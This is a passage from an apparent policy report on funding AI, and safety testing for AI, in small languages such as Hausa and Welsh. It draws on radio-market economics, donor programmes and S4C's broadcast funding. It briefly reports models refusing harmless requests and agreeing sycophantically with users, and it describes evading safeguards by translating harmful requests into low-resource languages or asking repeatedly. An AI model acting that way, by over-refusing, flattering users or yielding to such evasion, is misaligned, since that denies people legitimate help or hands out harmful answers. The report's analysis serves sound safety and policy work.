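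AI developers face a similar choice between a share of the English market and the whole of the Hausa one. But Anderson and Coate also criticise the older theory for assuming a fixed number of advertisements at a fixed price. In their model, where stations choose how many advertisements to run, the market can produce too much programming or too little, and one owner can serve the public better than two competitors. The theory therefore explains how a market could neglect small audiences, but data are needed to establish whether it does.

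The best data come from American cities. In *Preference Externalities*, Waldfogel (1999) uses that term for the benefit people get from living near others who share their tastes. For example, someone in Fargo, North Dakota, will find an Afghan restaurant only if enough other people there want Afghan food. Comparing 246 US radio markets in 1997, he found that an extra million black residents was associated with 6.9 more stations aimed at black listeners, while an extra million white residents was associated with 0.6 fewer. The number of Spanish-language stations likewise rose with the Hispanic population and fell slightly as the rest of the population grew. George and Waldfogel (2003), in *Who Affects Whom in Daily Newspaper Markets?*, found a similar pattern in newspaper buying.

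Audience figures hid much of the unmet demand for black-targeted radio. In cities with no black-targeted station, 17.3% of black residents were listening to the radio at a typical time, compared with 18.3% in cities with four or more. Most listeners without a black-targeted station used other stations instead. But in cities with four or more black-targeted stations, only a third of black listeners chose other stations. A company that sees Welsh speakers chatting in English could similarly miss that they would prefer Welsh.

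Bilingual people who switch to a service in a large language may also harm those who speak only the small one. Waldfogel's example is about apple and banana sellers, but the same arithmetic applies to languages. Suppose a service in the small language needs ten customers to survive. Five speak only that language, and five are bilingual and use the service because nothing better is available. If a better service opens in the large language, the bilingual customers switch to it, and the small-language service closes because it has only five customers left.

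But even someone who cared equally about everyone would build fewer stations for a smaller group, so having fewer stations is not evidence of unfairness. *Fixed Costs and the Product Market Treatment of Preference Minorities* (Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel, 2014) proposes a better test, which is how many new listeners each extra station would attract. In its invented example, a group of 1,000 people gets four products and a group of 500 gets one. The larger group's fourth product attracts 31 new customers. A second product for the smaller group would cost the same and attract about 62, but nobody supplies it because it would have to split revenue with the first.

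They then estimated a model of real stations, using 2005 data from 127 cities for black and white listeners and 83 for Hispanic and non-Hispanic listeners. A planner would have chosen the existing stations only if the planner valued a white listener two to three times as much as a black one, and a non-Hispanic listener 1.5 to 2 times as much as a Hispanic one. The gap was smaller for Hispanic listeners partly because they listened more to stations aimed at others. This fits the argument about bilinguals, since people lose less from neglect when they can use an alternative.

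The parallel with AI is imperfect. A radio signal fades with distance, whereas an online model can serve Hausa speakers in Kano, Niamey and London together. This helps when a language's speakers are scattered, but not when there are few of them. An extra listener costs a radio station nothing, while every chatbot answer uses computing power, and more of it in languages that the model splits into many tokens. This makes small languages less attractive to a company than small audiences were to a radio station.

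### Which parts of the work are public goods

The worked example treated the work as a single item, but its parts differ in who can use them and in whether the owner can exclude others.

| Part of the work | Can many developers use it at once? | Can the owner keep others out? | Public good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and example answers | yes | not once they are online | yes, if published |
| Tests | yes | only by keeping them secret | partly |
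| Safety filters | yes | not if anyone can download them | yes, if published |
| Post-training inside a closed model | no | yes | no |
| Monitoring after release | no | yes | mostly not |

*Text and examples* fit the definition best. They are also useful beyond their own subject. Conversations about farming, for example, can improve a model's ability to talk about health, according to the Center for Global Development. But some of the best material never becomes public. Jacaranda Health, a Kenyan nonprofit, adapted its service with more than a million real questions and answers about pregnancy and newborns. It does not share them, and may have to keep them private because medical conversations are sensitive.

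*Tests* become less useful once they are published, because developers can train on the questions. A funder may do better to keep part of a test secret and run it for any developer who asks. Little multilingual safety material is public in any case. *BabelSafe* (2026) lists six existing collections, and the broadest covers 28 languages. Lee and colleagues released the code for their Korean test but not their full instructions for writing and localising the requests, which they describe as proprietary. A team that wants to build a similar test for Hausa has to work out much of the procedure again.

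*Safety filters* trained on one language can also work in others. *CREST* (2025) describes filters trained on Hindi, Kannada or Sindhi and then tested on 15 Indian languages. The Hindi filter carried over best and the Sindhi one worst. Because Hindi has a large market, speakers of smaller related languages may get some protection from filters that companies paid for to serve Hindi speakers. Welsh and Hausa speakers don't have this advantage, because the closest relatives of their languages are even smaller.

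*Post-training a closed model* benefits only its owner's customers, unless the owner publishes the training examples. A government that pays for this work is subsidising one supplier and should at least ask for the examples in return. It should also test the resulting model, because locally made models are not necessarily safer. Of the four Korean-made models that Lee and colleagues tested, one refused about 19% of harmless requests, the highest rate in the study, and the other three gave more harmful help than the median model.

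A closed model in a language of 600,000 speakers still loses money, just as an open one does, because users keep most of the value. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) describes a method that could lower costs. It uses a well-supplied language as a guide and adjusts only the small fraction of the model's parameters that carry safety behaviour in both languages. If methods like this cut the total yearly cost in the example from $2 million to under $480,000, a company that won all the users could make a profit without a subsidy.

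*Monitoring* takes staff time, and an hour spent reading complaints about one model can't be spent on another. But some findings, such as a list of new slurs or frauds, are easy to copy and share.

### Does one unsafe language endanger everyone?

Some researchers argue that rich countries have a selfish reason to pay. Peppin and colleagues write that a lack of safeguards in many languages undermines safety for all users, and Nicholas and Bhatia warn that people could exploit such gaps to produce malicious code or disrupt an election. Someone in Ohio could use a translation tool to put a request for weapon instructions into Zulu, send it to an AI model, and translate the answer back.

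Economists call this a weakest-link good. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the supply of a public good is not always the sum of the contributions to it. Under the weakest-link rule, everybody gets only as much as the smallest contributor provides, while under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts. Varian compares the weakest-link case to a city wall that is only as good as its lowest point. Published Hausa examples are closer to the best-shot case, since one excellent collection is worth more than ten poor ones.

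The weakest-link claim holds only if models are least safe in the small language, and often they aren't. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected 1.9 million answers to the MultiJail requests in ten languages. They tested 61 configurations, each a model combined with a setting for how random its answers are. English was the least safe language in 22 of them, including all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, which gave unsafe answers 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. They also tested whether Grok was safer in small languages only because it failed to understand the requests, and found that this explained very little of the difference. OpenAI's GPT models showed the more familiar pattern and were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese.

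However, averages may understate the danger in small languages. Zhang and colleagues put each request to each configuration ten times and found that the answers varied more in low-resource languages. This variation matters because a person determined to get a harmful answer can keep asking and needs only one such answer.

The widest gaps are in small open-weight models, which are also the least able to help someone make a nerve agent. Someone intent on making one would look for the most capable model with poor safeguards, in any language that worked. The argument also doesn't apply to local accuracy, because a wrong answer in Welsh about prescription charges doesn't harm people in Ohio.

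Where the claim is true, it also weakens the case for public money. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, found in experiments that people free ride least under the weakest-link rule, as theory suggests, because nobody else's effort can make up for their own. A company controls every language of its own model. If a gap in Zulu lets English speakers get weapon instructions, the company's whole business is at risk, so it has a reason to close the gap however little Zulu speakers pay. The problem is harder between companies. In Varian's analysis, the party with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level of safety for everyone, which here means the most careless developer of a capable model. Paying a more careful company to improve its Welsh would not change that developer's behaviour.

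### Better models as a free benefit

A sceptic could also argue that public funding may be unnecessary, since the gap on harmful requests has nearly closed in most leading models. Companies improve their models for customers in large markets, and speakers of small languages benefit too. If that continues, money spent on Hausa safety training today may pay for improvements that would have come free in two years.

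There is some evidence that safety training in high-resource languages carries over to other languages. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, trained on examples in high-resource languages, gave the best combination of refusing harmful requests and replying in the user's language. Larger models also lost less general knowledge and fluency from safety training than small ones. But English examples alone did not make models safe in other languages, even for the same kinds of harm, and safety carried over best between closely related languages such as Polish and Czech. Oppong and colleagues also measured very weak refusal signals in Twi, Hausa and Amharic, which is further reason not to expect much safety to carry over, at least in small models.

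Companies rarely publish what they spend on each language, so it is also unclear how much of the improvement in leading models came without language-specific spending. Some companies may have paid for Bengali and Swahili examples because researchers had embarrassed them with MultiJail. If so, publishing a test was an inexpensive way to get companies to fund improvements. The same might work for Hausa, where a test would cost far less than a model.

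Free benefits can also disappear with the next release, as some did when GPT-6 Luna replaced its predecessor, and only testing in each language will reveal the loss.

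## Who pays for AI in small languages today

Technology companies, foundations and governments pay for AI in small languages. Most of the foundation and government money goes to collecting text and speech and to training models. Much less seems to go to safety testing. Funders do not report spending on safety testing separately, so any estimate has to come from counting projects.

### Companies

AI companies may well pay the most, since they train and test the models that most people use. They decide alone which languages get attention, and the decisions they announce tend to follow their markets. At India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Anthropic announced an office in Bengaluru and said that India had become its second-largest market (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The company is also working on locally relevant tests with three Indian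 organisations, Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI, according to *The Big Picture* (2026), a review of the summit by the consultancy The Asia Group. Digital Green advises farmers and Adalat AI works with courts, so these tests can cover local questions that a translated English exam misses.

The summit also produced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Cohere and several Indian developers announced on 19 February. The developers promised to strengthen testing in underrepresented languages and cultures, and to publish anonymised figures on how people use their products. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls the promise on testing the first of its kind, though it is not binding.

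The promise does not clearly cover safety. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* reports that India's technology ministry described the aim as effectiveness across languages, cultures and real-world uses. The Asia Group expects companies to report their progress through channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process, a framework in which they describe their own practices. A company could therefore keep the promise by testing in Hindi and Bengali, where it has customers, without ever testing in Fongbe.

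Bhatia and colleagues want independent researchers to run such tests and companies to publish detailed results. Some companies give outside researchers access to their models, but the companies choose the researchers. Bhatia and colleagues also cite a Microsoft Research survey which found that many languages with millions of users appear in only one benchmark. If a developer trains on that benchmark, outsiders have no other one to test its model with. They point to Samiksha, a set of tests for India, as a better approach. Microsoft and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, built it with community health workers, who explained which terms patients use and how long they want answers to be.

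The usage figures that companies are due to publish by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, could be as valuable to small languages as the tests. If companies break the figures down by language, funders will no longer have to guess how many people use chatbots in a language such as Hausa.

### Foundations

The Gates Foundation has given one of the few public estimates of what it costs to include a language in AI models. *Donors commit $10M to include African languages in AI models* (Cheney, 2025) quotes Zameer Brey of the foundation as saying that about 40 languages would need $50 million over four years, which is $1.25 million per language, or roughly $310,000 a year. In February 2025, a group of donors that included the foundation and the German, British and Canadian governments pledged $10 million for African languages, a fifth of the estimated total.

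The $310,000 estimate is far less than the $2 million a year in the earlier invented example of why companies underpay. If it covered the full cost of making a model safe and reliable, serving Hausa speakers would be profitable, because companies in that example collected $1.6 million a year from them. But the donors planned to fund open datasets, models and applications, and Brey described the goal as a body of text and speech that any developer could use. Testing every new model and reading complaints would cost extra, so the estimate is best read as the cost of starting work in a language.

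Much of the donors' money now passes through the Masakhane African Languages Hub, which grew out of a volunteer network of African language researchers. HapaKenya's *Masakhane Hub launches landmark funding initiative to scale AI* (2026) describes the hub's call for datasets in 50 languages and lists the backers as the Gates Foundation, Google's charitable arm Google.org, Britain's Foreign Office and Canada's International Development Research Centre. Google.org's contribution to the hub is $3 million for more than 40 languages, according to Google's *Supporting the future of AI Research in Africa and globally*.

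In May 2026 the hub, the Gates Foundation, Google.org and Microsoft opened a competition called LINGUA Africa. Vota (2026), in *Apply Now*, lists the most that each type of project could receive:

| Type of project | Cash | Computing credits |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting or translating data | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Building models, tests or tools | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Trying out an application in health, farming or another field | $250,000 | $400,000 |

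Winners have to publish openly licensed resources. The Masakhane African Languages Hub reports that it received over 800 applications and selected 26, some of which got computing credits but no cash. Aimuengheuwa (2026), in *Microsoft, Partners Launch $1 Million+ ‘LINGUA Africa Open Call’ Initiative*, puts the total at more than $1 million. If the total is close to that, the average project gets about $40,000, well under the lowest cash limit.

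Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* lists the winners, whose work covers more than 50 languages with over 500 million speakers. Ten of the 26 project titles mention health or medicine, and none mentions safety testing. Four projects include Hausa, and one of them, by the Nigerian group HausaNLP, adapts speech recognition to the dialects of Kano, Sokoto, Zaria and Katsina. This partly addresses the shortage of varied Hausa recordings described earlier. Another project will continually collect text in seven languages from community newsrooms in southern and eastern Africa.

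Microsoft also runs a European version. Microsoft's *LINGUA* lists 11 projects in 16 languages and dialects, which have over 65 million speakers by applicants' estimates. Awards were normally up to $50,000 but could be larger, according to Slator's *Microsoft’s AI for Good Lab Announces LINGUA Awardees*. These projects do include safety work. The University of Iceland is building open tests of model safety in Icelandic, and the University of Naples is working to protect speakers of Italian dialects from AI-generated health misinformation.

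The companies involved in these competitions help choose the winners and can train their own models on the published data. This gives them a sensible reason to contribute, but it worries some people in the field. Uyi Stewart of Data.org told Cheney that without trained AI specialists in Africa, large technology companies would be the main users of African datasets and local communities would gain little. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, keeps control of its recordings for a similar reason. The stronger complaint is that Google can download the data with no duty to improve its models in Chichewa, which would help health workers in Malawi even if others profited too.

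#### The coalition of September 2026

On 21 September 2026 the Gates Foundation announced a coalition that could in principle address that complaint, because its 60 signatories include both the people who collect data and the companies that train models. The Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) sets the goal that, within five years, an estimated 3.4 billion people whose languages are underrepresented should be able to use AI in their own language and voice. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and the OpenAI Foundation, as well as the World Bank, Unicef, Masakhane, Senegal's digital ministry and the language programmes of India and Singapore. Meta and Cohere, which joined the promise in New Delhi, are not on the list.

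The signatories call the work "a public good" in their joint statement, the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, and say that no single company, country or foundation can do it alone. They plan to work on four things:

- open data that any developer can use
- tests that measure progress towards the goal
- models and applications built from the data
- ways of reaching people that protect their privacy, their consent and their control over data

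They also want to make sure developers use the tests. That would be worth more than another dataset, because a published test can prompt companies to spend their own money.

The announcement includes no joint fund. The Associated Press' *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* (2026) describes the aim as better coordination of existing efforts. A week earlier the foundation had committed $1 billion to AI for health, education and farming, but that money is for much more than languages. The signatories will settle the coalition's structure and governance over the coming year, so it is not yet clear who will choose the languages or what happens to a member that contributes nothing, and free riding would be easy on these terms.

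The coalition promises "safe, effective AI services", but the part of its work headed "reaching people safely" concerns privacy, consent and data ownership. These matter a great deal to people who donate their voices, but they don't show whether a model's advice to a mother about her baby is right. The Associated Press cites an example from the foundation's own report. If a pregnant Malawian woman says that her water has broken, a model could mistranslate this as saying that she has thrown away water. Catching such errors will depend on what the tests include.

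### Governments

Governments usually fund AI in their own countries' languages first. This helps Romansh and Welsh, which have few speakers but are spoken in rich countries, and does not help languages in countries where the government is poor or uninterested.

#### Switzerland

Switzerland has gone furthest in building a model from scratch. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus 1.0 in September 2025 and Apertus 1.5 in 2026. The centre contributed over 10 million hours of processor time, according to EPFL's *Apertus*. The federal universities' governing system added 20 million Swiss francs for the wider research programme, according to EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative*.

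The larger Apertus model, with 70 billion parameters, occupied 4,096 processors for three months, or about 8.8 million processor hours, according to a talk by Schlag (2026), one of the project's leaders. At an assumed rental price of $2 to $3 an hour, a customer would have paid $18 million to $27 million. Apertus was trained on text in more than 1,000 languages, so the average is under 9,000 hours per language, worth at most $27,000. This average overstates the share of small languages, because a few large ones supply most of the text. Still, it shows why a shared model is attractive, since no one could have justified a separate training run for Romansh.

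Romansh also needed post-training. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes targeted work on its varieties, followed by a blind test in which bilingual people rated translations from 0 to 100. For German into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh, the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model scored 51.8 in version 1.0 and 77.1 in version 1.5. EuroLLM, an EU-backed model with nearly three times as many parameters, scored 3.5. The raters came from the team and its professional contacts, but bias is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

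Over the same period, however, the model's score for translating English into Hindi fell from 75.5 to 69.5, and its score for English into Ukrainian fell from 87.7 to 82.7. After a harder translation test in over 100 languages, Xu and colleagues concluded that they need to do more multilingual and multicultural post-training, which they plan for later versions. Apertus therefore covers a thousand languages in its first stage of training but far fewer in post-training, the stage that makes a model helpful and safe.

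Unlike most language programmes, the project budgets for safety. Before releasing Apertus 1.5, the team tested by hand whether it would help with weapons, cyberattacks or disinformation, or give harmful health advice. The team also published a charter of principles, which lets outsiders see what the developers were aiming for. A final training step, applied only to the smaller model, trained it to follow these principles. The university researchers who build the model work under a supervisory board instead of a ministry, an arrangement that resembles the buffer body of public broadcasting.

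#### Singapore and India

Singapore pays for SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asia, through AI Singapore, a national research programme. In December 2023 the government announced S$70 million (about US$52 million) for a two-year programme centred on SEA-LION. The early models covered 11 languages, including English and Chinese, so the budget came to nearly US$5 million per language, although it also paid for speech models and researcher training. The languages include Burmese, Khmer and Lao, in which several open-weight models were most inclined to agree with whatever the user had said. Few people in Singapore speak any of these three, so its neighbours get most of the benefit of including them. Singapore presumably gains influence, business and expertise.

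Recent SEA-LION versions adapt open-weight models such as Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. This is cheaper than training a model from scratch, but it makes the programme depend on companies continuing to give their models away.

India's electronics ministry launched Bhashini in 2022 to provide translation, speech recognition and speech synthesis in the country's 22 officially recognised languages. Bhashini pays for all of them, including languages such as Bodo and Santali that lack the large markets of Hindi and Bengali. The ministry funds the service and controls the body that runs it. That arrangement is less worrying for a translation tool than for a chatbot, because anyone bilingual can check a translation against its source text. India also subsidises computing for its own developers. At the summit, the government previewed plans to buy 20,000 more advanced chips, The Asia Group reports.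 Sarvam AI, whose earlier model did well when tested for sycophancy in Indian languages, also launched models there that cover all 22 languages.

#### Iceland and Wales

Iceland has fewer than 400,000 people, nearly all of whom can use English, so it is in much the same position as Wales. In 2019 its government began a five-year programme that paid universities and companies to produce open-source tools for speech recognition, speech synthesis, translation and spelling, and the data behind them. The programme's core projects did not include testing chatbots for safety, understandably, since it began before chatbots were widely used. Microsoft has given a grant for the safety tests now under way in Iceland.

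Iceland also tried working directly with a company. In 2023 about 40 volunteers helped OpenAI improve GPT-4's Icelandic by rating and correcting its answers. Iceland got attention that its small market would never have attracted, and OpenAI got free expert labour for a closed model. The arrangement was probably good for Iceland, but OpenAI made no lasting promise to maintain the improvements.

British public money supports AI in Welsh through UK-LLM, a project led by University College London with Bangor University and the chipmaker Nvidia. The team adapted Nvidia's open-weight models on Isambard-AI, a government-funded supercomputer in Bristol, and used machine translation to turn many English training examples into Welsh. The developers hope that public services will use the model. Translated examples are a cheap way to teach it to reason and converse in Welsh, but they lack local facts,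 such as that prescriptions are free in Wales, unless somebody adds them.

### The cost per language

The sums below show how unevenly the funding is distributed. They can't be added to get a total because some of them overlap. For example, Google.org funds both the Masakhane hub and LINGUA Africa.

| Programme | Money | Languages | Money per language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's programme that includes SEA-LION | about $52 million | 11 | about $4.7 million |
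| Donors' estimate of need in Africa | $50 million | about 40 | $1.25 million |
| Donors' pledge in February 2025 | $10 million | about 40 | $250,000 |
| Google.org's grant to the Masakhane hub | $3 million | over 40 | under $75,000 |
| LINGUA Europe, if each project got $50,000 | $550,000 | 16 | about $34,000 |
| LINGUA Africa | over $1 million | over 50 | about $20,000 |

LINGUA Africa spends about a fifth of a cent per speaker, and LINGUA Europe spends just under one cent. The amount per language matters more, since costs barely depend on the number of speakers, and $20,000 pays for little more than a modest collection of recordings.

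### Public testing

National AI safety institutes, which governments set up to test advanced models, have run joint exercises in several languages. The largest exercise focused on languages, led by Singapore and published in 2025, used over 6,000 translated prompts to test two open-weight models in English and nine other languages: Mandarin, Cantonese, Japanese, Korean, French, Malay, Farsi, Telugu and Swahili. The prompts covered privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around safeguards. Both people and a model marked the answers. A later exercise tested AI agents.

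These are the clearest cases of governments paying for safety in languages other than English, but their main purpose was to learn how to test. They did not lead to a permanent service that checks each new model. All ten languages have tens of millions of speakers, and only Swahili is clearly commercially neglected.

One defence of this choice is that models cannot yet be systematically tested for safety in most low-resource languages, as Song, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Building Safer AI for All Languages*, a joint article from South Korea's AI Safety Institute and the UN Development Programme. A model has to recognise the script, understand the request and follow instructions before testers can learn anything from its refusals. Testers learn little, for example, from the Bible verses that small models produced in answer to dangerous requests in Twi.

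This is a reasonable argument for spending on data first in Twi or Fongbe. It does not hold for Hausa, in which leading models can already converse, or for Welsh. The argument is also weaker for accuracy than for refusals, because a clinic needs to know whether a model produces nonsense in Twi as much as whether it is dangerous.

### How much goes to safety

No published budget divides the money between capability and safety, but the two LINGUA competitions give a rough idea of the split. Of their 37 projects, one, for Icelandic, is plainly a safety test, and another, from Naples, is about harmful misinformation. If each received the standard maximum of $50,000, the Icelandic test accounted for about 3% of the roughly $1.5 million awarded, and the two together for twice that.

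This probably understates the total. A project on Luganda medical speech has to check that its transcripts are right, which is safety work even if it isn't labelled as such. Apertus and the large companies also do safety testing within larger budgets. But they test their own products, and users need independent testing to trust a model's maker. It seems fair to guess that 3 to 10% of the foundations' language grants goes to safety, with independent testing near the bottom of that range.

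Translating and adapting the Korean safety test took an estimated 430 to 900 hours. Even at $50 an hour, 900 hours would cost $45,000, so one LINGUA Africa grant of the smallest size could pay to translate a similar test into Hausa. Marking the answers would cost extra.

### When the money stops

Donors can leave suddenly. The US Agency for International Development belonged to the group that pledged the $10 million, until the American government dismantled the agency in early 2025. The Gates Foundation is steadier, but it plans to spend its endowment and close by the end of 2045, and its grants end much sooner. When a grant ends, published recordings remain available, but the money to pay staff who check answers runs out. Developers who run applications on donated computing have to pay for it once their credits expire, which for the European winners happens within two years.

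Companies can change course even faster, and without telling anyone. A firm that loses interest in a market may stop testing its model in the languages spoken there, even though the model still answers in them. Users would see no difference until the answers got worse. The promises made in New Delhi include no penalty for stopping the tests.

Apertus has better prospects than most. Its developers plan regular updates over the coming years, according to EPFL's *Apertus 1.5*, and it has users who would want it to continue. The canton of Ticino translates sensitive government documents with it, and Bajour, a news site in Basel, uses it to search years of parliamentary transcripts. If the funding ends, the licence allows anyone to keep running the current version, but without updates it would lack information about new laws, medicines and frauds.

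The Swiss programme also offers a little help to other countries, whose researchers can apply for processor hours with a Swiss partner. It plans to give out 10 to 20 million hours in 2026, enough to train the larger Apertus model once or twice. EPFL limits large projects to one year and small ones to six months, so the offer suits training a model but not maintaining one.

Public testing of AI depends on governments' priorities. In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both still test models, but they now focus more on national security, which has little to do with whether a model answers a question about insulin correctly in Hausa.

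## Broadcasting paid for by fees and levies

An AI project for a small language usually depends on a grant that ends after a few years. Some broadcasters have steadier funding because a law or a regulator's order requires someone to pay every year. S4C, the Welsh-language channel, first got its money from commercial television companies and now gets it from the licence fee that households across the UK pay. Canada's Indigenous network receives a monthly fee for every cable and satellite subscriber. Radio and television in Romansh, Switzerland's smallest national language, receive a share of the fee that Swiss households pay.

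An obligation like this ought to limit governments' influence over broadcasters, since no minister has to approve a payment each year. Davies and Papagiannouli, who compared minority-language broadcasters for a 2018 review of S4C, cite a warning from the European Broadcasting Union that dependence on government grants exposes public broadcasters to political pressure. But governments and parliaments set the rules for fees and levies, and can change them. S4C is the best example, because British governments have changed its rules so often.

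### How S4C first got its money

Both main British parties promised a Welsh-language channel at the 1979 general election, according to BBC News' *New papers reveal hunger strike secret of S4C's birth*. The Conservatives won but changed their minds, and the home secretary, William Whitelaw, wanted to spread Welsh programmes over several channels instead. Some campaigners refused to pay their licence fees, and Gwynfor Evans, the president of the Welsh nationalist party Plaid Cymru, announced that he would fast to the death from 6 October 1980. On 17 September Whitelaw gave way and promised 20 to 22 hours of Welsh a week for an experimental period, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Welsh use civil disobedience to gain their own TV channel*. Cabinet papers released thirty years later confirm that the threatened fast was a key reason for the reversal.

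S4C went on air on 1 November 1982. It later told a parliamentary committee that its early funding came from a percentage of the ITV companies' advertising revenue across the UK, so advertisers trying to reach viewers in Kent helped pay for drama in Welsh. ITV could afford the charge because it had almost no competition for television advertising at the time.

The *Broadcasting Act 1990* kept the link to advertising but changed who paid. From 1993 the government paid S4C a sum equal to 3.2% of the previous year's total television revenues, out of money voted by Parliament. The minister could change the percentage only after consulting S4C and the television regulator and winning a vote in both Houses, and until the end of 1997 only to reflect the cost of transmission. The Act also required the BBC to give S4C at least ten hours of Welsh programmes a week for free.

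A share of advertising revenue rises and falls with the economy, whatever programmes cost to make. By January 1996 ministers were planning to change how S4C was funded, as questions in Hansard (1996) show. From 1998 S4C received the same amount as in 1997, increased each year in line with retail prices. This grant was worth about £100 million by 2009–10.

Guto Bebb, a Conservative MP who supported S4C, thought that linking its budget to prices had both helped and harmed the channel. In a debate in October 2010, he said the link had let S4C broadcast without worrying about ministers, but that managers had little reason to care about viewers because the budget rose even when audiences fell (Parallel Parliament, 2010). At times, he said, as few as 19% of peak-time programmes drew more than 10,000 viewers. He also doubted the audience figures because they left out young children, including five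 of the seven people in his own home, who watched a lot of S4C.

His criticism applies to any guaranteed income, including one for AI. Such an income can protect a body from interference by ministers, but it may also make the body slow to notice that few people use what it makes.

### The cut of 2010

In May 2010 a new coalition government asked S4C to return £2 million of that year's grant, about 2% of the total. *Betsan's Blog* (2010), written by a BBC journalist, sets out the correspondence. A senior barrister advised S4C on 21 May that any reduction would be unlawful, and its chair, John Walter Jones, refused the request the same day. The ministry's lawyers had already said that mutual agreement was the best way to recover the money. The formula had worked as intended, since the minister could not take the money back without S4C's agreement.

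The government then announced on 14 October that it would remove the formula, ending the link to inflation. Six days later it published its spending plans, and *2010 Spending Review* (Hunt, 2010), the culture secretary's letter to S4C, confirmed a cut of 24.4% in real terms over four years. A junior minister, Ed Vaizey, told MPs that S4C would receive £90 million in 2011–12 and £83 million by 2014–15. From 2013 most of this would come from the BBC's licence fee income instead of the Treasury's budget.

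Reviews of the licence fee normally involve long public consultation. According to Prosser's *BBC Licence Fee Frozen for Next Six Years* (2011), ministers and the BBC settled this one in three days of private talks, without consulting S4C. A committee of MPs later called the haste "regrettable" (BBC News, *S4C must stay independent after 'hasty' deal, say MPs*).

S4C threatened to take the government to court. Jones stood down in December, and in January 2011 the channel dropped the plan, according to BBC News' *S4C drops judicial review plans over funding*. By July, Hunt (2011) was telling Parliament that talks with S4C had made encouraging progress since a new chair was appointed. The culture secretary appoints the chair, so the minister who was cutting S4C's money also chose who would respond to the cut, though this doesn't prove that Hunt chose someone in order to end the dispute.

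Hunt also wrote that guaranteed, inflation-proof funding was "untenable in the current fiscal climate". The government had first planned to end the link to inflation by ministerial order, which would have required a consultation. Hunt argued that the consultation could not be meaningful because the government had already decided on the cut, so Parliament would make the change directly. The resulting law, passed in December 2011, requires the minister to ensure that S4C gets an amount the minister considers sufficient for its public service.

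This duty, which Hunt presented as a new protection, prevents a government from simply abolishing the funding, but it is much weaker than the formula. Under the old law, anyone with the price index could calculate what S4C was owed, and a court could enforce it. Under the new law, the minister judges what is sufficient, and a court would probably intervene only if that judgement were plainly unreasonable. The formula had protected S4C for about a year and a half after a government first wanted to take back some of the money.

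There is no sign that ministers cut S4C's funding to influence its news. Vaizey told MPs that his whole department had accepted a cut of 24 to 25%. The Plaid Cymru MP Hywel Williams replied that Arts Council England was losing only 15%, so ministers had evidently made choices within that total. Ministers did want S4C to have more effect on the language, as Vaizey told MPs in January 2011. Another Plaid Cymru MP, Liz Saville Roberts, reminded him of this when he returned to a committee some years later. She said that the cuts had by then reached about 36% in real terms and that 57% of S4C's output was repeats, according to the UK Parliament transcript.

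### From grant to licence fee

The new arrangement made S4C dependent on a much larger broadcaster with its own programmes to pay for. Under a 2011 agreement, the BBC contributed about £76 million a year. S4C kept its editorial and managerial independence but answered to the BBC Trust, then the BBC's governing body, for the licence fee money, and to the ministry for a small remaining grant (*Agreement reached on S4C funding and governance*). The grant proved less secure than the licence fee money. In 2015 the Treasury planned to cut it by about a quarter, but suspended the plan within months after protests.

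The 2018 review recommended paying S4C entirely from the licence fee, partly to protect it from political interference. The BBC resisted, but the change took effect in April 2022. Dorries (2022), in *Final determination of the 2022 Licence Fee Settlement*, added together three sums:

- £74.5 million that S4C already received from the licence fee
- £6.85 million to replace the government grant
- £7.5 million for digital services

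The total of £88.85 million stayed fixed for two years and was then to rise with consumer prices until March 2028. Prices rose by about 11% in those two years, but the first increase was only 6.7%, so S4C lost a good deal of spending power even though no cut was announced.

Nadine Dorries, the culture secretary, also asked for quarterly reports on S4C's budget and progress, and wanted to see its plans for the coming financial year before April. The licence fee had replaced government funding, but the ministry still supervised S4C's spending.

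### S4C's present terms

S4C receives £100.67 million in cash for 2026–27, plus BBC programmes worth £20.08 million, according to *S4C*, a profile by State Media Monitor, a research project that classes the channel as independent. The culture secretary sets the amount at each settlement. The culture secretary also appoints the chair and five to eight other non-executive members, who form the majority of the board. The board chooses the chief executive, who is also editor-in-chief.

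Section 63 of the 1990 Act also allows the culture secretary to forbid S4C to broadcast any material specified in a notice. S4C may tell viewers that it has received such a notice, which would make secret censorship difficult. State Media Monitor found no evidence that ministers had recently used the power to direct coverage, but S4C depends on their restraint. In 1988 the government used similar powers over the BBC and commercial television to keep the voices of Sinn Féin and other groups in Northern Ireland off the air.

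The UK government is reviewing how to fund S4C after March 2028, and the channel wants above-inflation increases, according to Nation.Cymru's *S4C seeks above-inflation funding as BBC cuts jobs in Wales* (2026). Meanwhile, the government must decide the future of the licence fee. *Backlash continues over proposal to extend BBC licence fee to streaming users* (Corbett, 2026) describes opposition to one option. Ministers in London make these decisions, but politicians in Cardiff want more influence over them, according to Mansfield's *Who decides what Wales gets to watch?* (2026).

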